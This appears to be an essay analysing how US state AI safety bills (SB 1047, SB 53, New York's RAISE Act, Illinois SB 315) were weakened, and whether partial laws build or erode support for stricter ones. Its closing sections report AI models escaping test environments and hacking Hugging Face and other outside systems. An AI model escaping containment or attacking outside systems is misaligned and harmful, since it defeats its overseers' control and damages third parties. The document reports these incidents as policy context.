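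In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's scope. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The August amendments addressed neither objection. Yet a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. The working group he convened after the veto may have changed his mind about scope, or the burden on companies may have mattered more to him than he acknowledged in the message.

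### SB 53

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was already much milder before negotiations began. It did not make companies liable for catastrophes or require them to be able to shut a model down. It followed the report that Newsom's working group published in June 2025, which recommended openness about safety practices and outside checks on them.

The bill grew stricter in July. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 so that an auditing industry would have time to develop. Developers would also have to report within 24 hours any incident that posed an imminent threat, and disclose whether they could shut down their models.

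SB 53 then went to the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in secret which bills go forward. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the bill came out weaker on 29 August and was weakened again on 5 September. In a second analysis, the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the cuts and said they were meant to address "opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and limited the full set of duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, up from $100 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, and only had to send the state confidential summaries.

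The July draft required companies to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves. A small change of wording in the September draft limited this to thefts that led to death or injury. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that anyone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone is hurt may therefore come too late to help.

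Wiener's spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had all taken part in the discussions. When the newspaper asked who had made particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer. One edit did make the bill stricter. It lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, after the chair of the privacy committee asked Wiener where the figure of 100 came from.

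Many opponents did not change sides. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that companies which had attacked SB 1047 over liability now objected to SB 53 over paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Calvin, by then at Encode. But Anthropic endorsed the bill, which passed the Assembly by 57 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

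The final law, SB 53, is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans, the state does not prescribe the contents, and enforcement mostly concerns whether companies publish their plans, follow them and tell the truth about them. The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is also the one Anthropic suggested. The main difference is that SB 53 leaves out a rule Anthropic had said it would support, which would have made a developer liable if its poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe.

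| Provision | SB 1047, February 2024 | SB 1047, passed August 2024 | SB 53 at its strongest, summer 2025 | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Who asked for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits before harm | For any violation | Fines only for harm or an imminent threat | For breaking the bill's disclosure and reporting rules | The same, with an exception for false statements made in good faith | Anthropic, July 2024 |
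| New agency | Frontier Model Division | Board of nine within an existing agency | None | None | Anthropic, July 2024 |
| Certification under perjury | Yes | No, an ordinary statement | No | No | Anthropic, July 2024 |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Required | Developer discloses whether it has it | Not required | No public request; SB 53 left it out after the veto |
| Third-party audits | "As appropriate" | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None | Opponents, unnamed, August 2025 |
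| Largest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | Opponents, unnamed, August to September 2025 |

The percentages for the August 2024 version come from the law firm Pillsbury. Under that version, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million, whatever the model cost. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that this comes to $20,000 per victim in a disaster with 50 victims.

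### New York's RAISE Act

For a few months New York looked like an exception. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing unsafe models. That autumn the San Francisco Public Press suggested that the bill might have withstood industry lobbying better than California's bill had.

But New York's governor can reopen a bill after it has passed by negotiating "chapter amendments" with its sponsor and legislative leaders, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the RAISE Act, and began by proposing to replace nearly all of its text with SB 53. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she treated this as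 her best offer, that legislators could not accept it, and that the talks seemed deadlocked.

The eventual agreement used California's law as its base and dropped the ban on releasing unsafe models. The law would now cover companies based on their revenue, rather than the cost of the computing they used, as the legislature had wanted, so it missed heavily funded developers with few sales. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the new maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the old ones.

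Legislators won some things back. Companies must report a serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having reason to believe it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Their safety plans must describe in detail how they will "handle" risks, where Hochul's draft had said "approach". A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

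Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 "on the basis of this agreement", according to her approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect in January 2027. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, considered the result a victory because it went beyond SB 53.

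### How MIRI's claims hold up

The evidence supports the claim that compromise removes binding provisions, though some of the cuts mattered less than they seemed to. After the veto, Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus argued in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that the perjury clause had been "arguably extraneous" and that "reasonable care" was a duty developers already had under ordinary liability law. They advised supporters of regulation to tailor future bills accordingly. But they also wanted to keep independent audits, which were cut. Both legislatures also voted to stop companies from releasing models that were too dangerous, but neither state's final law does so. Such a ban would have let a state stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and outside auditors could have checked whether the company was telling the truth.

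In California, the greatest loss of strictness came after the veto of SB 1047, when Wiener drafted a milder bill. After the August negotiations, SB 1047 still included the requirement to be able to shut a model down, the audits and the ban on dangerous releases. The new bill dropped all three, and only the audits briefly returned. Advocates who watch only the amendments to a single bill will miss this kind of weakening, because the sponsor makes the concessions while drafting the new bill.

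The three bills also offer evidence on whether starting with a stricter bill produces a stricter law. Suppose a governor will not sign anything stricter than 0.15 on the scale used earlier. Bills that start at 0.3 and 0.2 must then both be weakened to 0.15 to become law, so the stricter start gains nothing. If negotiators instead halved the strictness of whatever bill they received, the first would end at 0.15 and the second at 0.1, so asking for more would help. New York fits the fixed limit better, because the RAISE Act started out much stricter than SB 53 and ended only slightly stricter. However, Hochul had California's text to copy, so the two outcomes are not independent, and New York's legislators might not have won their 72-hour deadline if they had started from a weaker bill.

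If the outcome depends on how strict a bill the governor will sign, advocates gain most by getting him to accept a stricter one, which is roughly what MIRI means by getting policymakers to understand. Newsom's veto is weak evidence about whether a governor who understood the danger would sign such a bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but his message mentions attacks on infrastructure and other risks to public safety, not the end of humanity. MIRI could fairly reply that he had not understood the danger as MIRI sees it.

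People who understand the danger may still oppose strict laws. In its July letter, Anthropic asked for less enforcement while warning that AI systems would probably soon be able to act autonomously in destructive ways. Marcus complained about chief executives who thought AI might kill everyone but kept building it as fast as they could. A legislator could also accept the danger but oppose strict laws for fear of losing a race to China, or because they expect safety research to succeed.

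MIRI's "only if" claim is also doubtful. Its own strategy paper observes that elected politicians want to please their constituents, and that regulation becomes more likely as the public calls for it. A governor who privately thinks the danger is exaggerated might sign a strict law to win an election. MIRI could reasonably answer that such a governor would enforce the law halfheartedly, but that concerns how long the law would last more than whether it could pass.

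Supporters of partial laws often agree that the law left after erosion is too weak. Transformer doubted that SB 53 was strong enough to protect anyone from existential risks, and Marcus thought even SB 1047 would be only a start. But in MIRI's view, SB 1047 was already far too weak when Wiener introduced it, so erosion did not make it inadequate. Erosion matters most to people who think SB 1047's audits and ban on dangerous releases might prevent a disaster that SB 53's published plans would not.

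MIRI's reasoning also has a gap, because everything it says about compromise would apply to a bill for a worldwide halt, which would go through the same committees and reach the same governors, or their national equivalents. MIRI expects such a bill to survive because legislators who understood the danger would not bargain over it. The case for a full demand therefore depends almost entirely on that claim, and evidence that partial bills are weakened does little to support it. Until enough legislators are convinced of the danger, a halt bill would be weakened or fail like any other.

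### Two readings of the same bills

Supporters of a full demand can say that these proposals lost their binding parts even though they were modest. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called SB 1047 a "light touch" measure that codified promises the largest companies had already made. Wiener gave up provision after provision, and the governor still vetoed the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* called the amended version "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". Neither California nor New York has since enacted anything stricter. If asking for little does not satisfy the opposition, advocates may as well ask for what they think is necessary.

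Incrementalists can point out that the stricter California bill, SB 1047, died and the milder one, SB 53, became law. By September 2025, Californians could have SB 53 or nothing. In New York, legislators who kept negotiating after the governor's supposed best offer got a better law than California's. Concessions also won more support the second time. Anthropic gave SB 1047 only qualified approval after the August 2024 cuts but endorsed SB 53 outright, and SB 53 passed by wider margins, particularly in the Assembly.

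Both readings fit the facts because each side compares SB 53 with a different alternative. Incrementalists compare it with no law, and supporters of a full demand compare it with a law that would be enough. The incrementalists are right that SB 53 did not displace a stricter bill that was about to pass. But Newsom's veto does not prove that full demands fail, because the bill he vetoed was a partial measure that let companies go on building larger models. At most, his veto shows that a moderately strict partial law had less chance than a mild one.

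No legislature has enacted a full demand, and the bill to ban superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026 has not become law. So there is no direct evidence of how much a full demand would be weakened before it became law. The evidence about partial laws comes from only three related bills in two Democratic states. One senator wrote two of them, and one governor copied much of the third.

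### What could protect a demand from erosion

Advocates can publicly refuse to endorse a weaker text. Anthropic used the same tactic to push for a weaker text, offering its support only if all its changes were made, and it got most of them. The tactic works if the sponsor needs the endorsement and believes the threat. The three groups that sponsored SB 53 all still backed it after the September cuts. Once legislators know that a group prefers a weak law to none, they have little reason to fear that it will withdraw its support.

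Advocates who refuse a weakened law may end up with no law. Suppose the weak law is worth 0.1 and the stricter one 0.4, and that refusing the weak law leads to either the stricter one or nothing. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of getting the stricter law is more than one in four. Someone who thinks only a halt would be enough loses little by refusing, but also gains little unless the stricter law is a halt. Marcus thought the amended SB 1047 was badly weakened but still wanted it to pass. He feared that if it failed, people would conclude that big technology companies always win and would stop trying.

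Sponsors can also protect a provision by making the rest of the law depend on it. For example, they could write a law so that all of it lapses if a court strikes out its audit requirement. The February text of SB 1047 did the opposite, with a severability clause that would have kept the other provisions in force if a court struck one out. Linking the provisions might discourage companies that had come to rely on the rest of the law from challenging the audits in court. It would not stop legislators from weakening the bill, because they could delete the linking clause along with the audits. A stronger, political version is for the sponsor to announce in advance which provisions are essential and promise to withdraw the bill if it loses any of them.

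Either way, one unpopular provision can defeat all the others. If Wiener had made the perjury clause essential, SB 1047 might have failed in August over something that even sympathetic observers thought unnecessary. With a linking clause, a company that won a lawsuit over audits would also get rid of the whistleblower protections. Sponsors who want to use either device need to choose one or two provisions important enough to justify losing the rest, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models.

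Voters could also punish politicians who dilute a bill. The San Francisco Public Press cites a survey in which 70 per cent of Californians favoured strong AI laws, but such support only protects a bill if voters know whom to blame for weakening it. In California a committee made cuts in secret, nobody took responsibility for the later edits, and most legislators could truthfully tell voters that they had supported AI safety. New York's process was easier to follow because reporters attributed the rewrite to the governor.

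Organising voters around one provision of one bill takes money and years of work, and opponents of regulation can do it too. The New Republic reports that Andreessen Horowitz and people at OpenAI had a $100 million campaign fund to fight regulation. Voters may also punish the wrong people. Wiener and Bores sponsored the weakened laws, but they also wrote the stronger versions. If advocates campaigned against every politician who accepted a diluted bill, their first targets would be the few who had been willing to introduce a strict one.

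## Whether a partial law raises or lowers support for a stricter one

Incrementalists who accept a weakened law usually expect to seek a stricter one later. Their chances of getting it depend partly on whether the first law creates momentum, making the public and legislators want more regulation, or complacency, making them want less because the problem seems to be under control. The same law can have both effects on different people.

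The founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, hoped that SB 1047, as amended in August 2024, would be a foundation for California's policymakers to build on (Eleveld and Jaisimha 2024, *California SB 1047*). But they also feared it would let legislators ignore AI in later sessions, in the mistaken belief that it "took care of all that". The governor vetoed the bill, so we don't know which effect it would have had.

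### How a first law could change political will

Climate policy researchers have a detailed theory of how early policies can build support for stricter ones, which they call policy sequencing. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of it with examples from Germany and California. A government starts with policies that create benefits, such as subsidies for wind and solar power, and leaves a high carbon price until later. The subsidies make clean technology cheaper and help build companies that would profit from tighter limits on fossil fuels. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the hoped-for result a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. As the clean energy industry grows, it provides more support for ambitious climate policy, which helps it grow further.

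A partial AI law could work similarly. If it required audits, auditing firms would have a reason to defend the requirement and ask for more. A new agency would employ officials who could see where the law fell short, and accident reports would give legislators evidence they now lack. New York's RAISE Act creates an office that can write further rules. But California's legislature removed third-party audits from SB 53, so auditing firms lost a financial reason to support the law. Weakening a bill can therefore also remove some of the law's future supporters.

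The comparison with clean energy is weaker when the stricter law is a halt on building new AI models. A solar company gains from every tightening of climate policy, up to a complete ban on coal. A company that audits new AI models gains from stricter audits but would lose much of its business under a halt. So a law that creates auditors may build support for stricter regulation without building any for a halt. Companies that track chips or inspect data centres would still have plenty of work during a halt.

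A first law may also change what people think others believe. In *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022) expected people who read about reforms to infer that others cared about animals, and to care more themselves. They cite earlier research that found a similar process after gay rights reforms.

In the simplest account of complacency, legislators claim credit for the first law and move on, while voters stop worrying. People may also feel easier about a practice once the state regulates it. Harris and colleagues mention some evidence that regulating the death penalty encouraged death sentences, because it reduced jurors' anxiety and their sense of responsibility. Similarly, an official who would otherwise hesitate to approve a huge new data centre might approve it because the developer has filed a safety plan.

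### How a partial law could narrow the room for the next one

A first law could make a stricter one harder to pass even if it changed nobody's mind. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level, possibly zero, that the official does not control. The official wants to spend as much as possible and uses the fallback as a threat.

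Romer and Rosenthal proved that while the fallback is below what the median voter wants, raising it never increases the largest budget the official can get approved and usually reduces it. In their example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. Voters will approve an expensive new bridge to get rid of an old one in poor condition, but only a cheaper one, or none, if the old one is in good condition.

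In AI regulation, the fallback is the law already in force. Let q be its strictness on the 0-to-1 scale, and let m be the strictness preferred by the pivotal legislator, the lawmaker whose vote decides whether a bill passes. Suppose she dislikes a law that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. She will then accept any bill at least as close to m as the existing law is. If the existing law is laxer than she prefers, the strictest bill she will accept is 2m − q.

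Suppose there is no law yet, so q = 0, and she would prefer a law at 0.5. The strictest bill that can pass is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, an enforced halt. To her, a halt is 0.5 too strict and no law is 0.5 too lax, so she is indifferent, and in the model she votes yes when indifferent. Now suppose the legislature first passes a partial law at 0.3. That is 0.2 below her ideal, so she will accept a bill at most 0.2 above it, and the limit falls to 0.7. A halt could then pass only if her ideal rose to at least 0.65.

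| Existing law (q) | Legislator's ideal (m) | Strictest bill that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 1 |

Any increase in q lowers the limit by the same amount, and any increase in m raises it by twice that increase. A partial law therefore leaves room for a later bill as strict as the one that could have passed without it only if it raises m by at least half of what it adds to q. A mild disclosure law at 0.1 needs to raise m by only 0.05. Complacency lowers the limit further, as the fourth row shows, because the legislator's ideal falls while the existing law gets stricter.

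A campaigner who could win a halt straight away, as in the first row, would have no reason to pass a partial law first. The choice is harder when m is too low for a halt to pass with or without a partial law, say 0.4. If campaigners wait, they must raise m to 0.5 to win a halt, but if they first pass a law at 0.3, they must raise it to 0.65. Passing the partial law first therefore takes more persuasion, but it gives them whatever protection that law provides in the meantime.

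The model also implies that passing the strictest possible first law makes it harder to tighten later. A legislator whose ideal is 0.2 will accept a first law at 0.4. Once that law is in force, she will think it too strict, and nothing stricter can pass until her ideal rises above 0.4.

These results depend on several assumptions. The formula puts all AI laws on one scale, but a legislator who is satisfied with the rules on disclosure may still want chip tracking. It also assumes that she minds excess strictness and laxity equally. If she minded excess strictness twice as much, the partial law at 0.3 would lower the limit from 0.75 to 0.6, a loss of 0.15 instead of 0.3. Romer and Rosenthal model a single vote and leave sequences of votes for later work. Other theorists modeled each law as the fallback for the next vote and found that a proposer should sometimes seek less than she could get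 now. This happens when future proposers and those who can block them are likely to agree with each other, whether for reform or against it.

The main objection is that campaigners rarely control the agenda. A committee could rewrite SB 53, and a governor could rewrite the RAISE Act. If legislators can offer any amendment, they should end up near the pivotal legislator's ideal, m, wherever they start. The result is 0.5 whether the existing law is at 0 or 0.3, so the partial law does no harm unless it lowers m. If an opponent of regulation controls the agenda, no stricter bill reaches a vote, with or without the partial law.

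The argument applies best where advocates can force a yes-or-no vote on a fixed text. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that their model suits ballot initiatives like California's, in which citizens vote directly on a proposed law. A vote to ratify a treaty is fairly similar, since legislators can seldom rewrite what other governments have agreed to. An international halt would probably need such a vote, so the model may fit the last step of a campaign for a halt better than it fits the earlier state bills.

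School budgets in Oregon offer some evidence that support for a large demand depends on what happens if it is rejected. Until 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote often had little or nothing to spend. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets. But Oregon's voters could easily picture a school without money. A legislator who is not alarmed by the absence of AI law will not accept a halt to escape it, so campaigners gain little leverage over her by blocking partial laws.

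The bridge example also suggests that support for a stricter law depends on how content people are with the existing one, which can differ from how strict it is. A weak law could reduce that support more than its strictness would suggest if everyone believes it is working, but might not reduce it at all if it exposed a series of frightening accidents.

### Experiments in which a mild measure displaced a strict one

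Much of the experimental evidence on complacency comes from climate policy. In 2019 three researchers reported six experiments on whether a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forcing them, reduces support for a carbon tax. Their nudge would have required electricity suppliers to enrol customers in green energy plans unless the customers opted out.

In the first experiment, 201 online participants imagined they were policymakers. Half could introduce a tax of $40 per ton of carbon or do nothing, and 70 per cent chose the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent chose the tax. When the researchers repeated the test with 800 people, support for the tax was 72 per cent without the nudge option and 63 per cent with it. Among participants who had read more about what the tax would cost consumers, support was 46 per cent without the nudge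 option and 38 per cent with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Across all the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the usual conventions.

A mild measure seems to reduce support for a strict one only if both address the same problem. To test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, the researchers offered some of another 802 participants a nudge about retirement savings instead of green energy. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 per cent in the retirement group, but fell from 45 to 26 per cent among those offered the green energy nudge.

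Another experiment most closely resembles passing one law and then proposing another, because participants decided on the nudge and the tax in turn. Sixty-one per cent of those who decided on the tax first supported it, compared with 43 per cent of those who had just decided on the nudge. The gap was similar, 76 against 59 per cent, among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs involving public policy. Support for the nudge hardly changed with the order.

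The last experiment is more encouraging for incrementalists. Support for the tax was 70 per cent among people who considered it first and 60 per cent among those who considered the nudge first. But it was 72 per cent among people who considered the nudge first and were told how little it would achieve, and they liked the nudge about as much as the other participants did. Americans for Responsible Innovation did something similar when it criticised SB 53 soon after the law passed.

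Private efforts can have the same effect as mild policies. In a 2017 experiment, people who recalled what they had done to save energy at home became less supportive of government action on climate change. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Some first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste as individuals, which lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture.

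*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only in some conditions, such as when individuals rather than industry would bear the policy's costs. This is encouraging for advocates of audits or licensing, which mainly burden a few large companies. A halt would also affect people who hope for new medicines or cheaper services from AI, so complacency may reduce support for a halt more than for audits or licensing.

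All these experiments measure what people say within minutes of reading about a policy. A legislator deciding on a second AI law would have had years to see how the first one worked, and would also hear from lobbyists and voters. The results show that a mild measure can make a strict one seem less necessary, but they give little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

### Experiments in which mild measures helped

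In *More than Symbols*, Tallent, Jan and Sattelmayer (2026) found that a mild measure can raise support for a costly one. They asked 2,010 people in France about lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres per hour and banning domestic flights where a train takes less than five hours, both unpopular ideas. Some respondents read that the government would also make its own members travel by train, or would ban private jets. Neither addition would cut emissions much.

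Hertie School's *Symbolic measures boost support for ambitious climate action* (2026) reports that support for the speed limit rose from 49 to 75 per cent when ministers had to give up flying, and to 74 per cent with the ban on private jets. Both increases were about half a standard deviation. Support for the ban on domestic flights rose less, by 0.25 and 0.12 standard deviations. In interviews, people often complained that politicians and the rich did not follow the rules they set for others.

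Respondents rated each announcement as a whole, so part of the increase may reflect the popularity of the additions. In a second survey, of 3,300 people, the symbolic measures were more popular alone than combined with the costly ones. But support for the costly measures fell when the announcement ruled out the symbolic ones, which suggests that fairness also affected people's views.

The French respondents also could not choose the easy measure and refuse the hard one, whereas the participants who chose between a nudge and a tax could. This probably explains much of the difference between the results. A partial AI law that passes on its own likewise lets legislators accept a mild measure and refuse a strict one. If its sponsors put both provisions in a single bill, the mild one might help the strict one pass, as long as no committee separates them.

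Tallent and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that companies' own mild commitments can weaken support for regulation, but they expect symbolic measures to help when the state imposes them on powerful people. SB 53 has elements of both, since the state enforces plans that companies write themselves.

Neither set of experiments tests what happens when people live under one policy for years before considering another. Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues came closer in *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023). In June 2021, around the time of a referendum on a stricter climate law, they asked 1,511 Swiss voters to rate policy packages on a five-point scale. By then, Switzerland had subsidised renewable energy for more than a decade.

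Among people who said that earlier rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had not influenced them, average support fell from 3.04 for packages with no petrol tax to 2.66 for those with the highest tax. Among people who reported some influence, it fell only from 3.16 to 3.09. Voters in areas with many electric car charging stations minded a petrol tax less than voters in areas with none, but the stations made no clear difference to support for carbon taxes in general.

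Montfort and colleagues describe these results as correlations, since they could not randomly assign people to live under different policies. People who already like climate policy may be more inclined to say it has influenced them. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the difference was largest among right-wing voters, who usually oppose carbon taxes. But right-wing voters who take a subsidy for a heat pump may have differed from other right-wing voters to begin with. Years of subsidies also did not win a majority for the stricter law, which 51.6 per cent of voters rejected in the referendum. In 2023, 59.1 per cent accepted a milder law that relied on subsidies.

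*Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, a German survey experiment, found that moving from existing policies to more ambitious ones generally reduced support, especially when the description stressed higher carbon prices. Yet Germany is one of the two examples Pahle and colleagues use to illustrate how early policies can lead to stricter ones. Its government may have tightened its policies because industry and officials wanted it to, without the public becoming keener on each new step. Cases like Germany and California show only that sequencing can work, because they leave out places where no stricter policy followed the first.

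Climate sequencing usually gives voters something they can see, such as a cheaper car or lower heating bills. Most people would never notice a law that makes AI companies publish safety plans. If such a law builds support for a stricter one, it will probably do so through officials, journalists and the companies it affects.

### Reform and abolition in animal farming

Animal advocates have a dispute much like the one over AI. Some campaign for reforms such as cage-free eggs, while others want to abolish animal farming and fear that reforms will make consumers comfortable with it. Harris and colleagues tested this fear on 1,520 American adults. Each read a short article about either companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams. They then answered questions about animal farming, including whether they would support bans on factory farms and slaughterhouses.

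Readers of the article about reforms scored 0.14 points higher on a seven-point scale of opposition to animal farming than readers of the article about traffic. The difference was not statistically significant, and its margin of error ran from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.35. News of reform may have raised opposition a little or made no difference, but a large fall is unlikely. It also didn't persuade readers that farms treat animals well and, if anything, made them more doubtful.

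The same readers were slightly more supportive of further reforms, by 0.15 standard deviations. Harris and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence. If the result holds for AI, a disclosure law could help win audits without making a halt more likely.

Describing the problem worked at least as well as describing progress. The article about battery cages raised opposition to animal farming by a statistically significant 0.23 points and also raised support for further reforms. MIRI could cite this to support talking plainly about extinction. However, all the effects were small, and the article about reforms described companies' promises rather than a law. Sentience Institute, where two of the three researchers worked, reports that most researchers on animal advocacy expect welfare reforms to build momentum, but cautions that such agreement does not make a view highly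 likely to be right.

### Which partial laws are likelier to build support

None of these experiments asked about AI, so they can only suggest what to look for in an AI law. The most useful finding is that people who know how little a mild measure will achieve are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a strict one. In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a larger goal. A bill's sponsors could follow this advice by stating in its findings section which dangers the bill does not address.

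Legislators who pass a partial law may be reluctant to call it inadequate. A sponsor needs to convince colleagues that the bill is worth a fight with the technology industry, and a legislator who has just taken that risk wants to tell voters that the law made them safer. Advocacy groups are freer to criticize the law as soon as it passes, but if they do it too harshly, they may lose the support of legislators they need for the next bill.

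A partial law will probably build more support for a stricter one if it reveals problems than if it only reassures people. Reports of serious incidents could build that support if the public sees them. SB 53's confidential risk summaries will do less, because only the state sees them. A safety plan on a company's website is more likely to reassure people, since it describes what the company intends to do rather than what has gone wrong.

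Support for a stricter law also depends on who gains from the partial one. Independent auditors would push for more than published plans, and an agency with inspectors would probably push for more inspections. Large developers may support a disclosure law because they already do what it requires, and then oppose anything stricter. The most valuable supporters for a campaigner who wants a halt are people who would still have work once it began, such as those who track chips and inspect data centres.

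Those measures also do well in the agenda-setter model. A register of advanced chips restricts developers very little, so it would do little to reduce a legislator's willingness to go further, and it might increase that willingness by revealing the size of the largest projects. The riskiest kind of partial law is strict enough to satisfy the pivotal legislator, gives the public no new information, and has a title that suggests the problem is solved.

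## Whether an enacted partial law becomes a floor or a ceiling

Support for stricter rules achieves little if an existing law forbids them. A partial law is a floor if later rules build on it, and a ceiling if opponents can use it to block them. SB 53, in force since January 2026, has been a floor so far, but it could become a ceiling if Congress made it a national standard and barred the states from going further.

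Just before the final votes on SB 53, Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies feared the bill would lead to more regulation. OpenAI compared it to a 1970 California environmental law that began as a simple requirement but led to lawsuits that held up construction projects. Albergotti was also told that the White House saw the bill as another reason for a federal block on state AI rules.

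### How other states built on SB 53

New York used SB 53 as the base for the amended RAISE Act and added a few stricter provisions. Illinois went further with SB 315, which its legislature passed in May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Like SB 53, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take enormous computing power to train (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). But it also requires independent auditors to examine the developers' safety practices every year. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes this requirement as the law's main advance. California's legislature had cut audits from SB 53 about ten months earlier.

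A stricter law in one state can affect developers everywhere. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) also thinks the three state laws could become a national standard in practice. If they are right, Illinois has partly restored nationwide what California removed.

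SB 53 may deserve only some of the credit. ARI pointed out in 2025 that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with third-party audits. SB 53 gave Illinois a text that a large state had enacted and the industry had survived, but it was not the source of the audit idea.

### How California has enforced SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The signed law treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, which probably explains the state's answer. Senator Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed the broader SB 1047.

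Incrementalists had hoped that incident reports would give legislators evidence for stricter rules. SB 53 makes this difficult even when a company does report, because the bill text, published by the law firm Sidley, exempts the reports from California's public records law. When the governor proposed stricter rules in November, his office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. SB 53 had not required anyone to report the best-known one. This gap in the law seems to have done more to justify stricter rules than the reports the law produced.

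The hack also changed OpenAI's position. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company already bound by a law may want it tougher for its own reasons, for instance if the new duties would also apply to its rivals.

SB 53 allows fines for companies that break their own published promises. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had done so. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including ones on the danger of losing control of a model, and that the group says it did not publish them for its newest models. Even if a court agreed, SB 53's low maximum fine would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

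Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face hack the same month and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). SB 53 is of limited help with such a claim because it sets no minimum level of safeguards.

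### California's second round

In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. He had also recently signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

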